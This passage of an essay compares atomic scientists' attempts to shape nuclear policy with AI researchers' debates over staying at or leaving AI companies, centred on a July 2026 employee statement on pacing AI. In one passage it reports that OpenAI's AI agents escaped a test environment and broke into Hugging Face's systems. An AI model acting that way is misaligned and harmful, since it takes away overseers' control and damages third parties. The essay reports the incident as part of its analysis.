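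The study is dated 3 August, and on 11 August Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban. He had already chosen a test ban, and the promise of one had helped persuade other countries that May to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. France had just moved toward zero as well. But his own departments were divided over whether to allow small tests, and the panel had rebutted the technical arguments for allowing them. Of all the advice described here, this comes closest to having settled a decision. It could have that influence because the panel's members had read the classified test data and some of them had designed the weapons.

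The panel also made its advice conditional on steady support for a large program to study, maintain and rebuild the weapons, and the laboratories received billions of dollars a year for it. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, complained in *Stockpile Stewardship* that the Department of Energy had asked JASON such narrow questions about this program that the answer to all of them was bound to be yes. The group also pointed out in *No Serious Problems* that the Pentagon still wanted to be able to design new weapons under a test ban. The bargain preserved the laboratories and their skills, but without it their directors would probably have opposed the treaty, and Clinton could not have ignored them.

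The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999, partly over doubts about detecting small tests and keeping old weapons reliable, and it has never entered into force. Drell's panel had noted that very low limits would be hard to monitor, but had not studied the problem in detail. Supporters of renewed testing, writing in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2025), cite a State Department finding that Russia has carried out nuclear tests in secret since 1996.

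## What people at AI companies have taken from this record, 2021 to 2026

Many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies believe that the systems they build could escape human control. Some hope to make the technology safer from inside, and others have resigned and spoken out. In the 2020s, these researchers and the people who advise them began looking to the atomic scientists for guidance.

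### The argument that staying fails

In a 2021 study for the research firm Bismarck Analysis, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis examined how Szilard, Bohr and others tried and failed to influence nuclear policy in the 1940s. In a passage that Langosco quotes, they concluded that anyone who wants reliable influence over a decision has to be the person making it. Leaders could ignore even scientists who had prestige, expertise, sound arguments and access.

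Lerangis drew on the same research for a 2021 Palladium article, *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, which compared Szilard with Vannevar Bush. Szilard was used to physics, where a newcomer with a good idea could win over the leading scientists directly, and he expected Washington to work the same way. When he told James Byrnes in 1945 that scientists should advise the cabinet on nuclear weapons, Byrnes disliked "his desire to participate in policymaking." Szilard could collect signatures, but he had no organization behind him and nothing to bargain with.

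Before Bush asked Roosevelt in 1940 to approve a new agency for weapons research, he had won over key people in the military, Congress and the administration. The meeting with Roosevelt took less than ten minutes. Once in charge, he had little patience with scientists who went around official channels. When Ernest Lawrence pressed him to speed up work on fission, Bush told him to complain through the organization or act on his own as an outsider.

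But Bush succeeded in getting weapons built, and when he wanted restraint he did no better than Szilard. He never got his 1944 paper on international control to Roosevelt, and in 1952 he could not persuade Acheson to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test.

Langosco applied the study to AI in 2022. Many researchers at leading companies took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but Langosco thought this would not be enough unless such people made the crucial decisions, such as whether to train a seemingly safe model with a hundred times more computing power. Langosco fully accepted only a weaker form of the thesis, which is that people who want influence need to understand the institution they work in. Some forum writers went further, arguing that safety researchers who join a company to build up influence are repeating the physicists' mistake, and that doing nothing would be better than helping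 to speed up the technology.

A commenter named Ramiro replied to Langosco that Bohr and Szilard had far more influence than the average scientist and failed because the task was so hard. Officials saw them as experts on making the bomb and had no reason to defer to them on using it. Ramiro pointed to cases where scientists got their way, including the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering and the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer. He thought the scientists in those cases were no more influential than Bohr but wanted something closer to what governments wanted, and Langosco agreed.

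The later nuclear record supports Ramiro. Burja and Lerangis based their rule on a few years in which American leaders were at war or expected to keep a monopoly. Eisenhower's advisers in 1958 and Sidney Drell's panel in 1995 had no decision-making power, but each helped a president do what he was already inclined to do.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a more mixed verdict in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He credits Szilard with persuading Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had mismeasured graphite and relied instead on heavy water, which was hard to obtain and easy to attack. Ord concedes that the Germans might have missed Fermi's paper anyway, since they seem to have overlooked a Soviet one with accurate figures. He concludes that the atomic scientists foresaw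 the main issues and had some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall. Their technical work, passed on by spies, also sped up the Soviet bomb.

### Rotblat as a model

Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies how AI systems learn, drew a different lesson from the same history in *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, published in Scientific American at the end of 2024. When Cooper began to worry about the social effects of AI research, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton suggested looking to Oppenheimer's life for guidance. Cooper read three biographies of him and was certain only of not wanting a life like his. Cooper preferred the examples of Lise Meitner, who refused to work on the bomb, and Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project.

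Cooper's modern examples include Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI because it trained its models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Another is Meredith Whittaker, who spoke up at a Google staff meeting in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that would help target drones. Whittaker's case is an argument for staying, because she was still an employee when she objected and workers pressed Google into dropping the project. Rotblat's departure in 1944 changed almost nothing at Los Alamos.

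Michael Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University, also saw a parallel. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026), he wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns almost from the start but lacked the power to set limits. This puts their doubts too early, since few people at Los Alamos questioned the work before Germany's defeat. Many AI researchers, by contrast, worried before they started. Some joined the leading companies because they thought the technology was dangerous, according to an article in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) on why top AI researchers are leaving their companies.

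### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems' abilities could then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

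Szilard's petition is the obvious comparison, but the two documents differ in almost every respect.

| | Szilard's petition, July 1945 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | No atomic attack unless Japan had refused detailed surrender terms | Tools that would make it possible to slow AI development later |
| Addressed to | President Truman | The US government |
| Publicity | Secret until 1957 or 1958 | Public from the first day |
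| Signers | 70 people at one laboratory | 1,171 people at several companies, including chief scientists |
| Superiors' response | Groves held it for a week and later had it classified | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Risk to signers | Official displeasure, and possibly trouble with later clearances | Probably small at companies that endorsed it |

The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, several founders of Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The equivalent in 1945 would have been Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton signing Szilard's petition. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signers kept their names off the public list. A copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic employed almost half of the signers.

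Most employees did not sign the open letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff signed. The estimate relies on LinkedIn profiles and counts everyone from researchers to salespeople.

Company support made the statement harder for the government to ignore, but weaker as evidence of dissent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed pacing with White House officials. Four days before the statement appeared, OpenAI and other companies had backed a letter supporting open AI models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anyone can download and modify such models, which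 would make a slowdown harder to enforce.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thought the signers had softened their message too much. They opened by writing that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this was not guaranteed. Soares compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is somewhat or extremely likely to collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz, who quotes this criticism at length, answered that the statement was deliberately vague so that people could sign it even if they disagreed about how great the danger was and whether it was time to act.

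Szilard had made the same compromise when he softened his petition to win over the chemists. The softened version set a condition that officials could claim the Potsdam Declaration had met. The 2026 request has a similar weakness, because a government could fund research on pacing AI for years without ever slowing AI down.

A letter closer in subject to the 1945 petition got less support from company leaders. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that act without human control. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked for the government that would use the bomb,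 so they had no employer who could refuse on their behalf. An AI company can refuse, but the Pentagon's response to Anthropic showed that the government may punish it.

### What followed

By September some of the signers were making stronger claims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its development work after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

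The day before the statement appeared, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips that help China build powerful open models, according to Axios.

Mowshowitz noted that some opponents dismissed any effort to prepare for a slowdown as a pursuit of profit. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the statement with mixed feelings, partly because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve their own interests. The scientists of 1945 never faced this suspicion, because they had no business to protect. Company leaders do have a business to protect, so their support gives opponents a reason to distrust the employees' request, even if the employees are sincere.

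### Who controls the information

Wartime secrecy separated atomic scientists who had the same doubts, and Szilard apparently never learned how much support he had at Oak Ridge. In 2026, employees of rival AI companies who signed the statement could see one another's names on a public website. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

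But the companies still control most of what outsiders would need to know. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that the public and policymakers could not make democratic decisions without better information about training and how companies use their newest models internally. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that if rules covered only public models, companies might keep their most advanced systems private, where nobody could examine them independently. Trade secrecy is easier to loosen than wartime secrecy was, because a legislature can require disclosure without exposing a military plan.

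Secrecy can also hide mistakes about safety. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that this could not happen. Ord is glad they checked but objects that secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists wanted the bomb to work.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, used this episode as a warning about AI in a comment on the July statement. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project's scientists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but went ahead with the test. This is inaccurate, since the main concern about the air was nitrogen and the scientists had calculated that it would not ignite. Ord's criticism is a better warning for AI companies, which also do much of their own safety testing.

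### Leaving and speaking

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee, then resigned on 8 September and left the industry. In a post published that day and reprinted in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Rotblat, by contrast, had left Los Alamos under a cover story and did not publish his reasons for forty years.

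Coxon's warning spread widely. Lambert (2026) points out in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that earlier researchers who quit over safety had reached few people outside their own community. Lambert thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's recent scientific breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen. Sakharov's 1968 essay also depended on timing, since a decade earlier he would have had almost no way to reach readers.

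*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some of Coxon's senior colleagues stayed at Anthropic and publicly endorsed his view. American weapons scientists had much less room to do this after 1954, when Oppenheimer lost his clearance in a case built partly on his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb.

AI researchers who leave their companies can still lose money for speaking out. 不懂经, summarizing *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees, reports that companies may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to criticize the company. This is far milder than a prison sentence, but the shares can be worth a lot. Employees also complained that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. After leaving, some turned to public advocacy or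 to auditing AI companies.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he quit, argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. His comparison concerns how to run a dangerous industry and does not address whether its scientists should stay.

### Does safety work also advance the product?

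Much AI safety research aims to make models behave as their developers intend, which can also make them easier to sell. Partly for this reason, Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that people should not do such research at the leading companies. Ellen adds that managers can move safety staff onto product work, and that findings about dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. A company that looks serious about safety can also recruit idealistic researchers more easily.

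A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, disagreed, saying that working at one of these companies could be the best step for some people, even in a job unrelated to safety. Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turned down such a job, someone less concerned about safety would take it. The commenter also thought colleagues would find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a safety specialist, because worrying is part of the specialist's job.

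Hans Bethe similarly said he joined the hydrogen bomb project because somebody else would do the work if he did not. Many physicists were replaceable, but Sakharov's ideas of 1948 and 1954 would have been hard to replace, and a few AI researchers may also be hard to replace. The commenter's point about engineers has better support. Bethe's 1958 panel and Drell's 1995 panel were influential partly because their members included people from the weapons laboratories.

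Safety and performance are probably harder to separate in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. Sakharov's calculation of the harm from fallout did not make any bomb more powerful, and he halved the power of the 1961 bomb when he removed its uranium layer. An AI researcher who finds a way to make a model follow instructions reliably has usually improved the product. Ellen's objection is therefore strongest against that kind of work. It is weaker against research on detecting dangerous behavior, though a company can also use that research as a reason to release a model sooner.

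### Rivals

Ord hoped in 2022 that AI would not produce the same kind of arms race, because the world was not on the brink of total war and the new technologies were not weapons. The 2026 signers described intense competition between companies and between countries. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race toward self-improving AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

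This competition is a problem for the rule that Burja and Lerangis proposed. Amodei runs a leading AI company and is a decision-maker by any ordinary standard, but he does not control the other companies, and he signed a statement that companies are under heavy pressure not to slow down alone.

Several signers were most worried about other countries. Zhao thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily but saw an arms race with China as a much greater threat. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed but insisted that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advance.

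Fear of a rival has misled people before. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project to beat a German bomb that never came close to completion, although Ord considers this a reasonable choice given what they knew. In the late 1950s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, but in 1961 American intelligence could find only four. The Soviet hydrogen bomb program was real, but Herbert York still concluded that the United States could safely have waited, because it had a large lead and would have detected a Soviet test. People who want to slow AI development would need to know how large their own lead is and whether they could detect a rival's progress in time.

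AI training is likely to be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground or leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect, while a company can train a model inside a data center that looks much like any other. The signers recognized this problem when they asked for technical tools before any slowdown.

In this respect their request is more like the 1958 Geneva meeting of experts than Szilard's petition. That meeting helped bring about a halt to testing, but opponents of a permanent ban then cited each new doubt about detecting tests to argue against it.
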